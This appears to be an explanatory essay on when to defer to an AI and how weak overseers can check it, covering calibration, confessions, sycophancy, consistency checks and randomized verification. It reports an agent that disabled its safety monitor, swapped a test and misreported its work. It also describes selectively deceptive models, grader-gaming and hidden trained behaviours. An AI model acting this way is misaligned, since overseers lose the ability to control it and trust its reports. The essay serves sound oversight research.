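Even if the manager has established that the AI is right more often than she is, she still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, bases her account on what she calls conscientiousness, using one's faculties as well as one can to get the truth. A conscientious person will sometimes judge that someone else is more likely to reach the truth than she is. Zagzebski holds that the other person's belief is then a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", as Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, quotes her. Philosophers call this view preemptionism.

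The main argument for deferring to the AI comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose the AI is right about 75 contracts in every 100, the manager, reading alone, is right about 60, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 45 of the contracts, and the AI will be right about 30 of those. If the manager always follows the AI, she is right 75 times. If she sides with herself in a third of the disagreements, picked at random, she is right only 70 times. Overriding the AI lowers her accuracy on average unless she has some way to pick out the cases where she is more likely than the AI to be right.

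On the rival total evidence view, the authority's opinion is one reason to weigh with the others, although it may be by far the heaviest. When the manager and the AI disagree, the odds are still 2 to 1 in the AI's favour, so a manager who weighs everything correctly still goes along with it every time. The two views differ in how confident she should be. On the total evidence view, she should be 82% sure of the AI's answer when they agree and 67% sure when they don't, whereas a preemptionist would be 75% sure throughout. If she would sign only at 80% or above, she would sign when they agree on the total evidence view, but never as a preemptionist.

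They also differ on how the manager could find mistakes. The AI gets 25 of the 100 contracts wrong, including 15 of the 45 on which she and the AI disagree. If she can afford to send 45 contracts to a lawyer, she will catch 15 errors by sending those and about 11 by choosing 45 at random. But if she has stopped forming opinions, she has no disagreements to guide her checks, so critics object that replacing one's reasons prevents one from detecting errors. Zagzebski says that replacing reasons doesn't mean ignoring them, so a preemptionist could presumably treat a disagreement as a sign of a possible error while still believing the authority. Jäger reports doubts about whether anyone can attend to reasons that seem good and give them no weight.

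Grundmann (2021), in *Preemptive Authority*, defends a version in which laypeople set aside only the reasons that belong to the expert's field. Jäger explains that on Grundmann's view they may still reject a claim because other authorities disagree, because it contains a logical mistake, or because it implies something false about another subject. The manager could therefore reject a review that contradicted itself on page 30, but these grounds would not help her catch a coherent mistake about Schedule 4.

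In their workshop paper *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger's chapter has the same title), Constantin and Grundmann argue that the layperson should stop relying directly on her own evidence. She loses nothing by this, they argue, because an authority's belief typically reflects a better evaluation of that evidence than she could make. Jäger replies that authorities are not omniscient and may lack some of her evidence. The manager, for example, might remember a phone call, which the AI wasn't on, in which the buyer's negotiator insisted on full compensation for late deliveries.

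A distinction from the philosopher Ned Hall helps here. A database expert deserves deference because she has more information, and an analyst expert because she is better at working out what the information supports. Adam Elga develops the same idea for advisers who lack something that one knows oneself. Write P for the manager's probabilities, Q for the AI's, and H for the claim that the firm's liability is limited. If she defers to both the AI's information and its reasoning, then

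$$P(H\mid Q(H)=x)=x$$

If she has evidence E that the AI lacks, such as the phone call, she can defer to its reasoning alone, by adopting the probability that it would give H on the supposition that E is true:

$$P(H\mid E,\;Q(H\mid E)=x)=x$$

In practice, she tells the AI about the call and asks again. This is sensible when the AI reasons well and is honest. But she sees only what the AI reports, which may differ from what it computes, Q. A sycophantic AI may also change its answer because she sounds worried, not because the call is evidence about the contract.

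Both sides agree that a layperson needn't defer to an expert about something she can check equally well. Jäger discusses an example from Constantin and Grundmann in which an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear evening and can't see it. Constantin and Grundmann say that the question no longer falls within the astronomer's authority. Jäger finds this odd, because the same would apply if the comet appeared, and the astronomer would then lose her authority by being right.

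Jennifer Lackey concludes in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that people should neither always replace their own reasons with an authority's nor always add the two together. She has also objected that someone who grew up among fanatics will choose fanatics as her authorities, and that preemptionism then gives her no way to correct them. Jäger answers that fanatics aren't authorities if an authority must actually be in a better position to know. He admits that this doesn't solve the novice's original problem of picking the right authority.

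### Lange's conditions for deferring to an AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems could be authorities, but thinks that the usual objections to preemptionism then apply with more force. Because such a system has an excellent record, its users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. It shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them of a mistake. A doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasons at all. The last two objections fit an image classifier better than a chatbot, which readily hedges and explains its answers, though it may not hedge more when it is wrong.

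Lange's alternative is a total evidence view. Users should defer to a proven system by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of these cases:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

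A preemptionist could accept much of this, since authority is always relative to a domain and Grundmann already lets the disagreement of other authorities count. The main dispute is over the user's independent reasons.

The manager can use the phone call as such a reason. The other conditions are harder for her to apply. She can notice recurring errors only if somebody can recognise an error, and when an AI is far ahead of everyone else, there may be no comparable authority to disagree with it. If she sees none of the four warning signs, she defers, so she accepts any error that nobody has noticed, just as she would under preemptionism. Lange grants that the account is demanding and that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities. He thinks narrow medical-imaging systems come close when they have passed rigorous clinical validation and clinicians have a way to question odd results.

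Direct replies to Lange are hard to find, but other philosophers dispute whether AI systems can have this standing. *Experts or Authorities* (2024) denies that they can have genuine expertise and rejects the suggestion that people would be obliged to rely on a highly accurate system. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that an AI can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that it may be both an expert and a scientific instrument. Little of this affects the manager, because a system's 75% accuracy does not depend on how philosophers classify it. A difficulty that Lange (2026) raises in later work on therapy chatbots may affect her more. People tend to anthropomorphise a chatbot over long conversations, so carefully limited deference may gradually become more like trust.

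### How far a clean record reaches

Suppose someone checks 300 of the AI's answers, on questions drawn independently at random, and finds no errors. If the AI's error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when p is 1%. An AI that erred 1% of the time or more would therefore get all 300 right less than one time in twenty, and in this sense the checker can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For n answers with no errors, the bound is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 error-free answers to get below 0.1%.

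Such a record would be worth far more to the manager than a reputation for being right 75% of the time, and she wouldn't have to understand how the AI reads contracts. But the calculation applies only to questions from the population that supplied the 300. Imagine 1,000 contract questions, of which a lawyer could settle 900, while nobody can at present settle the other 100, perhaps because they turn on how forty clauses interact. The 300 must come from the 900, because nobody can mark an answer right or wrong without some way to tell. The error rate over all 1,000 is

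$$0.9\,e_{\text{checkable}}+0.1\,e_{\text{uncheckable}}$$

The manager can infer from the record that the first rate is below about 1%, but the second could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall error rate could therefore be almost 11%, with most of the errors on the questions where the manager most needs help.

The AI may do worse on questions the overseer cannot check than on those she can, though sometimes it will do about as well on both. A question that is hard for people to check, because it is long or new or has many interacting parts, may well be hard for the AI too. Its developers could also directly correct only the mistakes that somebody could recognise.

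Some of the 100 questions may be possible to check, but expensive. If the firm paid senior lawyers to spend a month on each of 300 hard questions, picked at random, the bound would cover hard questions of that kind. Others will become checkable with time, like Goldman's eclipse, but the manager has to sign before any dispute reaches a court. She could build a track record for the AI now from old contracts that courts have already interpreted, provided it hadn't read the rulings. *Evaluating expertise*, a forum post, suggests looking at how an expert reaches her answers as well as how often she is right, because this gives a better idea of how far her expertise generalises. How well this works for an AI depends on whether the reasoning it displays is the reasoning that produced the answer.

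Unlike a mistaken source, which errs on questions beyond its ability, a deceptive source can choose which questions to answer wrongly. A clean record is strong evidence against a system that lies whether or not anyone can check, since one that lied on 2% of questions would pass 300 checks only about once in 430 attempts. The record is no evidence against a system that is as capable as an honest one and lies only where nobody can check. If the manager initially thought an honest system was 19 times as likely as such a deceiver, 300 or even 3,000 clean answers to checked questions should not change those odds.

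An overseer can make this kind of selection harder by collecting all the answers before choosing at random which to check. A deceiver that lied on any checkable question would then risk exposure. It could still lie safely on questions that nobody can check, and it might recognise many of these from the questions themselves.

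## Asking the same source again: self-reports, consistency and repetition

When nobody can check an AI's answer directly, the manager can still ask the AI how sure it is, ask whether it cut any corners, or repeat the question in other words. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described how this kind of inquiry can go wrong. Roxanne drives a car whose fuel gauge she has never tested. One morning the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full. She compares the reading with that belief, sees that they match, and counts the reading as accurate. She does this every day for a month, finds no errors, and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

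Vogel called this bootstrapping. Almost everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge, but the faulty step is hard to identify. If the gauge is reliable, so is her way of forming beliefs about the tank. She can read a dial, and generalising from thirty cases is normally fine. Vogel meant the case as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a reliable process.

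Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable will also let them use that knowledge to certify the source. He called the result "easy knowledge". A theory that requires them to know first that the source is reliable avoids this, but must explain how they could find that out without using some source. William Alston had earlier described arguments that use a source to certify itself as epistemically circular. The conclusion isn't among the premises, but nobody could rely on the premises without already assuming the conclusion. Alston thought this circularity was unavoidable for sense perception, because people can test their senses only by using them. But he recognized that a fortune-teller could vouch for a crystal ball in the same way.

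A broken gauge would have passed Roxanne's test as easily as a working one, because she only compared the gauge with itself. If the manager asks her AI to confirm each of its fifty findings, she is likewise comparing the AI only with itself, and it could confirm all fifty even if some were wrong.

But Roxanne could have learned something from the gauge alone. If it reads half full in the morning and full in the evening, and she hasn't added any fuel, at least one reading is wrong. To see this, she needs only to know that a fuel tank doesn't refill itself. Conflicting answers can therefore expose a source's error without outside help, which asking the source whether it is reliable can't do. A source's statements about itself can still be useful if somebody has compared such statements with the facts.

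### How sure the model says it is

An AI's confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. The manager could then use that confidence to decide which findings to send to a lawyer. Early research was encouraging. According to *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026), Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large models could estimate, to some extent, whether their own answers were correct.

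ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

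The Brier score also rewards a model simply for being right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, and it would have scored about 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score was lower, so its confidence helped separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Stated confidence is therefore informative for some models, but an overseer needs to know which ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites broad evaluations in which models were systematically overconfident, the prompt had large effects, and no method of asking for confidence always worked best.

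The choice of score can also mislead researchers. Saadat and Nemzer asked four models for their confidence from 1 to 100, added that number to a model's total when it was right and subtracted it when it was wrong. They conclude that Gemini 3 Pro was the best calibrated, with 13,795 points over 200 questions. But it got 169 right and 31 wrong, so it would have scored 13,800 by saying 100 every time. A model that was nearly certain of every answer, including its mistakes, would get about the same score. GPT-5.2 scored only 8,543 because it got fewer questions right, but it could only have got that total if its confidence in its wrong answers averaged about 71 or less.

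A model may also have better information about its accuracy than it reports. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes while producing its output. One direction in these activations carried well-calibrated information about whether the answer was right. The model's stated confidence depended on another direction, almost at right angles to the first. Adjusting the activations brought the stated confidence much closer to the internal estimate. The manager can't make this adjustment through a chat window, but a developer could make it for her.

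### What the model says it did

Models do worse when they have to describe their own conduct. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) in nine evaluations of behaviours such as caving to pushback, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. They then asked each model to predict how often it would do these things in different situations. The predictions correlated with the measured behaviour at only 0.04, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they showed the models the exact test questions. It was 0.28 when they asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, so the models gained nothing from being asked about themselves.

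In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked how often it would abandon a correct answer in each of many academic subjects, and it answered 0% for all of them. The average behaviour of the other models better predicted the subjects in which it would do so. Asking models about themselves consistently made their answers more flattering. Their self-reported rates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points below their estimates for AI agents in general.

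A model that has just finished a task could in principle report what it did, and OpenAI has tried to train a model to do so. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produced a second output, a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed and says whether it did. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting that it cheated.

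In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't keep to those lengths, but labeled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" to fool the grader. It then reported the mismatch in its confession. Across OpenAI's tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in half of the cases, it would have concealed nearly 9% of its violations.

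A model could also learn to cheat on its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that it usually won't, because admitting something true is easier than constructing a convincing lie. If a false denial would fool the judge half the time, honesty still earns more reward as long as the judge recognises an honest admission more than half the time. That should be easy when the model can point to the line of code where it cheated. In the word-count task, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the main answers and the confessions. The model learned to deceive the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and the share of violations it admitted eventually approached 100%.

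Almost all the failures to confess came from genuine confusion, such as when the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions could therefore help the manager a lot if her AI had understood Schedule 4 and kept quiet about it, but if it never made the connection, it would have nothing to confess. Barak and colleagues point to two more gaps. In tests where a model had a motive to score badly on purpose, it often admitted giving wrong answers without explaining why. A model may also answer its overseers' questions honestly but leave out what they didn't think to ask about.

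Training can also make a model confess less often. *AuditBench* (2026) showed this in copies of Llama 3.3 70B that were each given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained not to admit it. Confessions can also be false. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary copy of the same Llama model admitted to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

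ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 one of OpenAI's own agents, while moving a program to a new set-up, removed the connection to a safety monitor and then falsely told the user that it hadn't. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) adds that the agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, had been told never to disable the monitor. It passed the job to a subagent with a looser requirement, and both agents treated the looser requirement as permission. The finished work replaced a test that checked the monitor was present with one that checked it was absent. The agent first reported that the job was done without mentioning any of this, and denied it only when the user asked directly.

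OpenAI says the behaviour may be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but that it has no satisfying explanation yet. The agent may have lied or lost track of what it had done. Either way, the result was the same for the user, who had asked exactly the right question. Anyone could have read the replaced test in the code without having to trust the agent.

### "Are you sure?"

People often challenge an answer to see whether the speaker stands by it. This works if the speaker is more likely to change the answer when it is wrong than when it is right. Saadat and Nemzer challenged first answers to 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, replying "Are you sure?" in one conversation and "You are wrong!" in another.

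| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When the questioner merely expressed doubt, GPT-5.2 gave up 72 correct answers and corrected only 6 wrong ones. It stood by 61 correct answers and may have stood by as many wrong ones. If so, an asker who took its firmness as a good sign should have become less confident, since the answers it stood by were right only 50% of the time, compared with 67% for all its answers before the challenge. Gemini 3 Pro did much better, giving up 2 correct answers and correcting 7 wrong ones. Even so, if it kept all its other wrong answers, the answers it stood by were right 87% of the time, compared with 84.5% before the challenge.

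*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) also found that a Qwen and a Llama model abandoned 42% and 43% of their correct answers under pushback, but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that empty challenges made the model abandon correct short answers, but that neither challenging it nor asking again corrected wrong ones.

Huang and Zhang (2026) made the most careful measurements, in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, which tested eleven more recent models. They replayed each conversation with and without the challenge to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. On moral questions, the ranking of models by how much they gave way when a user stated the opposite opinion had almost no correlation with the ranking when a user just expressed doubt. A model that holds steady under one kind of pressure may therefore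 give way under another.

On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang could also see why models changed their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to redo the calculation when challenged. It showed its working in 15% of replies without a challenge and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges. When it did, it reached the correct answer about nine times in ten. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and when a user gave a contrary opinion, it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. Asking "are you sure?" helped when it prompted a fresh calculation, so the manager would do better to ask for the calculation.

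Even then, the model may defend its mistake. On 21 of the problems, Huang and Zhang inserted a full derivation into the conversation as though Sonnet 4.6 had written it, then expressed doubt in one of two ways. Under the first, the model abandoned a correct derivation 6% of the time and a faulty one 57% of the time. Under the second, the figures were 4% and 38%. If an answer has a 75% chance of being correct and the model keeps it when challenged, that chance would rise to 87% after the first kind of challenge, or 82% after the second. This is a real gain, but it comes from one model on a narrow task, and the model abandoned wrong answers less often when they came with a faulty derivation than when they were bare numbers.

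### What questions can extract from a liar

Logicians and mathematicians have long studied how to get the truth out of somebody who doesn't always tell it. In 1996 George Boolos published what he called the hardest logic puzzle ever. It involves three gods named True, False and Random. True always tells the truth, False always lies, and Random answers by tossing a coin. You have to find out which god is which by asking three yes-or-no questions, each addressed to one god. The gods understand English but answer "da" or "ja", and you don't know which means yes.

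One solution is to ask a god about its own answer. True and False both reply "ja" to the question "If I asked you whether X, would you say ja?" exactly when X is true. Suppose that "ja" means yes and X is true. Asked about X, False would lie and say "da". The truthful answer to the longer question is therefore no, so False lies again and says "ja". The two lies cancel. The meaning of "ja" cancels too, so False would still say "ja" if it meant no.

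Random's answers carry no information, so the questioner must first find a god who isn't Random. The questioner asks the middle god, in this form, whether the god on the left is Random. If the reply is "ja", either the left god is Random or the middle god is Random and answered randomly. In both cases the god on the right isn't Random. By the same reasoning, "da" means that the left god isn't Random. The questioner can decode the answers of the god found this way, and two more questions to that god are enough to identify all three.

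The puzzle is solvable because the asker knows exactly how each god may fail, whereas the manager doesn't know this about her AI. False is as useful as True because he always lies. The method would fail with a god who lied only when it suited him, because he might not tell the second lie that cancels the first.

A second problem requires less knowledge of the liar. Alfréd Rényi in 1961 and Stanisław Ulam in 1976 each asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find a number when some answers may be false. In Ulam's version, someone thinks of a number between one and a million and may lie once. Without lies, it takes 20 questions, because each answer can halve the possibilities and 2²⁰ (1,048,576) is the smallest power of two above a million.

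To see how much one lie costs, suppose that there are *q* questions. For any particular number, the answerer can produce *q* + 1 different sequences of answers, one with no lie and one for each place where the lie could go. If two numbers could produce the same sequence, the asker couldn't tell them apart. So a million numbers need a million times *q* + 1 different sequences, and there are only 2 to the power *q*:

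$$1{,}000{,}000\times(q+1)\le 2^{q}$$

With 24 questions, the left side is 25,000,000 and the right side is 16,777,216, so 24 are too few. With 25 questions, the left side is 26,000,000 and the right side is 33,554,432, so the bound allows 25, and the following method achieves it. The questioner asks for the number's 20 binary digits, one at a time, and then asks five more questions, each about whether a certain group of those digits contains an odd number of ones. Each digit belongs to a different combination of two or more groups, which is possible because five groups have 26 such combinations. If the answerer lied about a digit, the answers about the groups that contain it won't match the digits given, and the combination of mismatched groups identifies the digit. If only one group is mismatched, the lie was about that group. This is a Hamming code, which engineers use to correct errors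 in computer memory.

Five extra questions thus fully protect against one lie, while repeating every question until two answers agreed could take 41 questions in total. The asker doesn't need to know beforehand which answer will be the lie, but she does need a limit on the number of lies. Joel Spencer and Peter Winkler showed in 1992 that if more than a third of the answers may be lies, no number of questions makes her certain of winning. If the answerer sees all the questions before replying, the limit drops to a quarter.

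The game also assumes that the answerer knows the number. If he chose 700,000 but now misremembers it as 700,001, he will answer all 25 questions sincerely, the five group questions will reveal no error, and the asker will announce 700,001. The method corrects a false answer by using its conflict with the other answers, and his answers are all consistent with each other.

### Errors that vary and errors that persist

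Suppose that the manager puts the same yes-or-no question to her AI 11 times, in 11 new conversations, and accepts the majority answer. If each reply has an independent 25% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only when six or more replies are:

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}(0.25)^{k}(0.75)^{11-k}\approx 0.034$$

Repetition has cut the error rate from 25% to about 3.4%, and more repetitions would cut it further. But suppose the AI is always right on three-quarters of such questions and always wrong on the rest. A single reply is still wrong 25% of the time, and taking the majority of 11 replies, or even 11,000, doesn't lower that rate. Mistakes that return each time someone asks the same question are persistent errors.

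Real systems presumably make both kinds of error. Suppose the AI is persistently wrong on 20% of questions and slips in one reply in sixteen on the other 80%, so that its overall error rate is again 25%. Taking the majority of 11 replies removes nearly all the slips and leaves an error rate of almost exactly 20%. Repetition can even lower accuracy. On a question that the AI gets right 40% of the time, the majority of 11 replies is right only about 25% of the time.

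The manager can't tell from the average error rate which situation she is in, but she can learn something from the replies. If they split seven to four, the AI's answer is unstable and she should get help with it. Huang and Zhang found that pressure also has the most effect on such questions. A mildly worded contrary opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often when a model's own replies were close to evenly split. If all 11 replies agree, she can rule out frequent random slips but not a persistent error, which would also produce 11 identical replies. *Not One Belief* found that asking again didn't correct wrong answers, which suggests that many errors on short factual questions are persistent.

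To get past a persistent error, or a lie that the AI repeats, the asker has to change the question. In some mathematical problems, the asker can randomise the question so that a source that is wrong about one case has to answer about others.

### Looking for contradictions

To test models on tasks where nobody can say what the right answer is, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for sets of answers that break a rule people can understand. A strong chess engine evaluates positions better than any human can, but it gave opposite evaluations to some pairs of boards that are equivalent under the rules and should have received the same one. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse over the years, which a record can't do. A model acting as a judge refused a defendant bail, then granted it after the researchers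 added a felony to his criminal history.

In each case, a person who couldn't do the task could see that something was wrong. But the checks didn't show which answer was wrong. For example, one of two opposite evaluations of the same chess position may be accurate.

Daniel Paleka and others extended the method in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), which measures inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, the trader can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents, with a winning bet paying one dollar. She collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar. Forecasters that were more consistent by this measure also tended to be more accurate. Consistency can therefore help in choosing between forecasters, even if it is little evidence that any one forecast is right. A forecaster that gave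 every fair coin a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails would be perfectly consistent but wrong.

The manager can use the same approach. She starts a new conversation, so that the AI can't adjust its reply to fit its review, and asks how much the firm could owe at most if every delivery were two months late. She doesn't mention the cap. If the AI works out a sum above the limit in clause 31, it has contradicted its own review. This question is better than repeating the first because it leads the AI to the schedule by a different route. Developers can go further and rewind a model to an earlier point, so that it answers each question without seeing the others.

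Suppose that 98% of right reviews and 70% of wrong ones pass this test without a contradiction. A right review can fail because the AI may get the second question wrong. The manager's confidence rises from 75% to only 81% if there is no contradiction, but falls to 17% if there is one. She can learn much more from a failure than from a pass, and this imbalance grows as the system gets better at keeping its answers consistent.

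### When the overseer is another model

Developers often use one model to check another's work, since people are slow and expensive. If the two models make the same mistakes, asking the second is much like asking the first again. It is hard to tell how similar they are from how often they agree, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 80% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, proposes a measure of how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what would be expected from their accuracy.

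The paper found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. If that continues, the models best able to check a strong system will also be the most likely to make the same mistakes. The paper also found that a strong model learned more from a weaker model's labels when the two knew different things.

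Blandfort and Pawar were studying self-knowledge, but their data show a similar overlap. They tried to predict each model's behaviour from the average of the others. The correlation was 0.83 for which academic subjects a model found hard, 0.89 for where it would cheat on a task, and 0.67 for where it would give up a correct answer under pressure. There was no correlation on one test of whether agents follow company policy. These figures describe where models fail, and two models can fail on the same subject with different wrong answers. They still suggest that an overseeing model will often be weakest where the system it oversees is also weak.

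Shared errors can make a check worse than no check. The manager's agreement raised her confidence in the AI from 75% to 82% because her errors were independent of the AI's. An overseeing model might also be right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions, but wrong on all 25 that the stronger system gets wrong and on 15 others. The two would agree on 85 questions and be right on 60 of them, or 71%, so the overseer's agreement should slightly lower confidence in an answer. The stronger system would be right on all 15 questions where they disagree, so an overseer that approved only the answers it agreed with would approve every error and reject only correct answers. Having a second system argue against the first could help if it brings out evidence that the overseer would otherwise miss, but not if all three overlook the same schedule.

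## Checks that catch any wrong answer, whoever gives it

For some problems, a weak overseer can run a check that any wrong answer will almost certainly fail, no matter who produced it or why. Agreement doesn't give the same assurance, because two AIs may share a mistake and one AI may repeat the same mistake 11 times. In 1977, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published one of the simplest checks of this kind, which tests whether two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) were multiplied correctly.

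Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices A and B by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose an overseer who can't afford that asks a stronger system for the product and gets back a matrix C. She can check it as follows:

1. Toss a coin 1,000 times and write the results as a column r of ones and zeros.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and reject C if the two final columns differ anywhere.

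Multiplying a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix by a single column takes a million multiplications, so one round takes about three million and 20 rounds take 60 million. That is 6% of the work of finding the product, and for 10,000-by-10,000 matrices the share would be 0.6%.

A small case shows how the check works. Suppose that

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

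The 51 should be 50. If both coins give a one, A(Br) is (41, 93) but Cr is (41, 94), so the overseer rejects C. If the first coin gives a one and the second gives a zero, both results are (19, 43) and C passes. The mistake is in the second column, so C fails whenever the second coin gives a one.

The same reasoning works for matrices of any size. Suppose C has a wrong entry in column j, and every coin except the j-th has already landed. In the row with the wrong entry, changing the j-th coin from zero to one changes the gap between the two results by the size of the error. The gap can't be zero for both values of the coin, so at least one of them exposes the mistake. A wrong product therefore passes a round at most half the time. Lecture slides from UIUC (2019) state that it passes k rounds with probability at most 1/2ᵏ, which is one in 1,048,576 for 20 rounds.

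A correct product always passes, so passing 20 rounds multiplies the odds that C is right by more than a million. The manager's better check on her contract review multiplied the odds by 9. The rounds are independent because their randomness comes from the overseer's coins, whereas an AI can repeat the same error each time it is questioned. But the system must commit to C before it has access to the coin results. If it had them in advance and the j-th coin gave a zero, it could put any numbers in column j without affecting that round's result.

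### Soundness and completeness

Computer scientists call the strong party in such an exchange the prover and the weak party the verifier. They judge the verifier's procedure by two properties:

- **Completeness:** some honest prover can get the verifier to accept every true claim with high probability.
- **Soundness:** no prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim with more than a small probability.

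Freivalds' check has perfect completeness, and after 20 rounds its soundness error, the chance of accepting a false claim, is below one in a million. Soundness covers every possible prover, so the verifier doesn't have to know whether the source is mistaken or deceptive, or how clever it is. Completeness is a much weaker guarantee because it requires only that a suitable prover exists, and the one she is talking to may not be suitable.

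A traditional mathematical proof leaves no room for error if every step is right. *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2008) describes proofs that carry some chance of error, but that chance has an explicit bound, which repetition can reduce. An overseer has no such bound if it knows only that an AI has been right on 75% of similar questions.

### Checking and correcting a program

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan applied this idea to ordinary software. Their program checker takes a program and one input, and decides whether to accept the program's answer on that input. It may run the program on other inputs to do so. Under the definition in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers* (Devadas and Rubinfeld, 2014), the checker must, with probability at least two-thirds, pass a program that is right on every input and fail one that is wrong on the chosen input. If the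 program is right on the chosen input but wrong on another, the checker may pass or fail it. The checker therefore checks a single answer, which is usually what the person asking wants to know about.

UC Davis' *Lecture 10* uses a version of Freivalds' method, which checks matrix products, as an example. Fast programs for multiplying matrices are complicated and so more likely to contain bugs, but the check is simple. An overseer could instead compare the program with a second one written for the same job, but Warmbrand (2003) warns in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that the second program's author may well have made the same mistake.

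Checking can expose a wrong answer, but the overseer may still need the right one. In 1990 Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that for some problems she can get it from the same program that made the mistake. Suppose a program is meant to multiply by 7 and keep the last two digits. It is wrong on 10 of the 100 inputs from 0 to 99, including 3, for which it always returns 20 instead of 21.

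The overseer picks a random number r from 0 to 99, say 58, and asks about 61 and 58 instead. The program replies 27 (from 427) and 06 (from 406). She subtracts and gets 21, the right answer for 3. This works because the function f is linear, which means that

$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

If the overseer keeps only the last two digits of x + r, the result is equally likely to be any of the 100 inputs, because r is. Each of her two questions therefore has a 10% chance of landing on a bad input, and the chance that at least one does is at most 20%, whatever x is. If she makes 11 tries, each with a new r, and takes the most common answer, she goes wrong only if six or more tries fail, which happens at most about 1.2% of the time. Asking about 3 directly 11 times would have given her 20 every time. Repetition can remove the error here because randomising the questions makes it vary from try to try.

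Rubinfeld and Chronis (2006) use a variant in *Lecture 2* that splits x into two random parts and adds the program's answers for them. They prove that it works when the program is wrong on up to an eighth of inputs. The overseer still has to establish that the error rate is that low, and self-testing can help. She picks random numbers a and b and checks that the program's answers for a and b add up to its answer for a + b.

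A function can pass most of these tests and still be far from linear. Rubinfeld and Chronis give an example, due to Don Coppersmith, of a function that returns 0 for multiples of three, 1 for numbers one above a multiple of three, and −1 for numbers one below. It passes the addition test for seven-ninths of all pairs, yet the closest linear function matches it on only a third of inputs. They add that any function with a pass rate above seven-ninths must be fairly close to some linear function.

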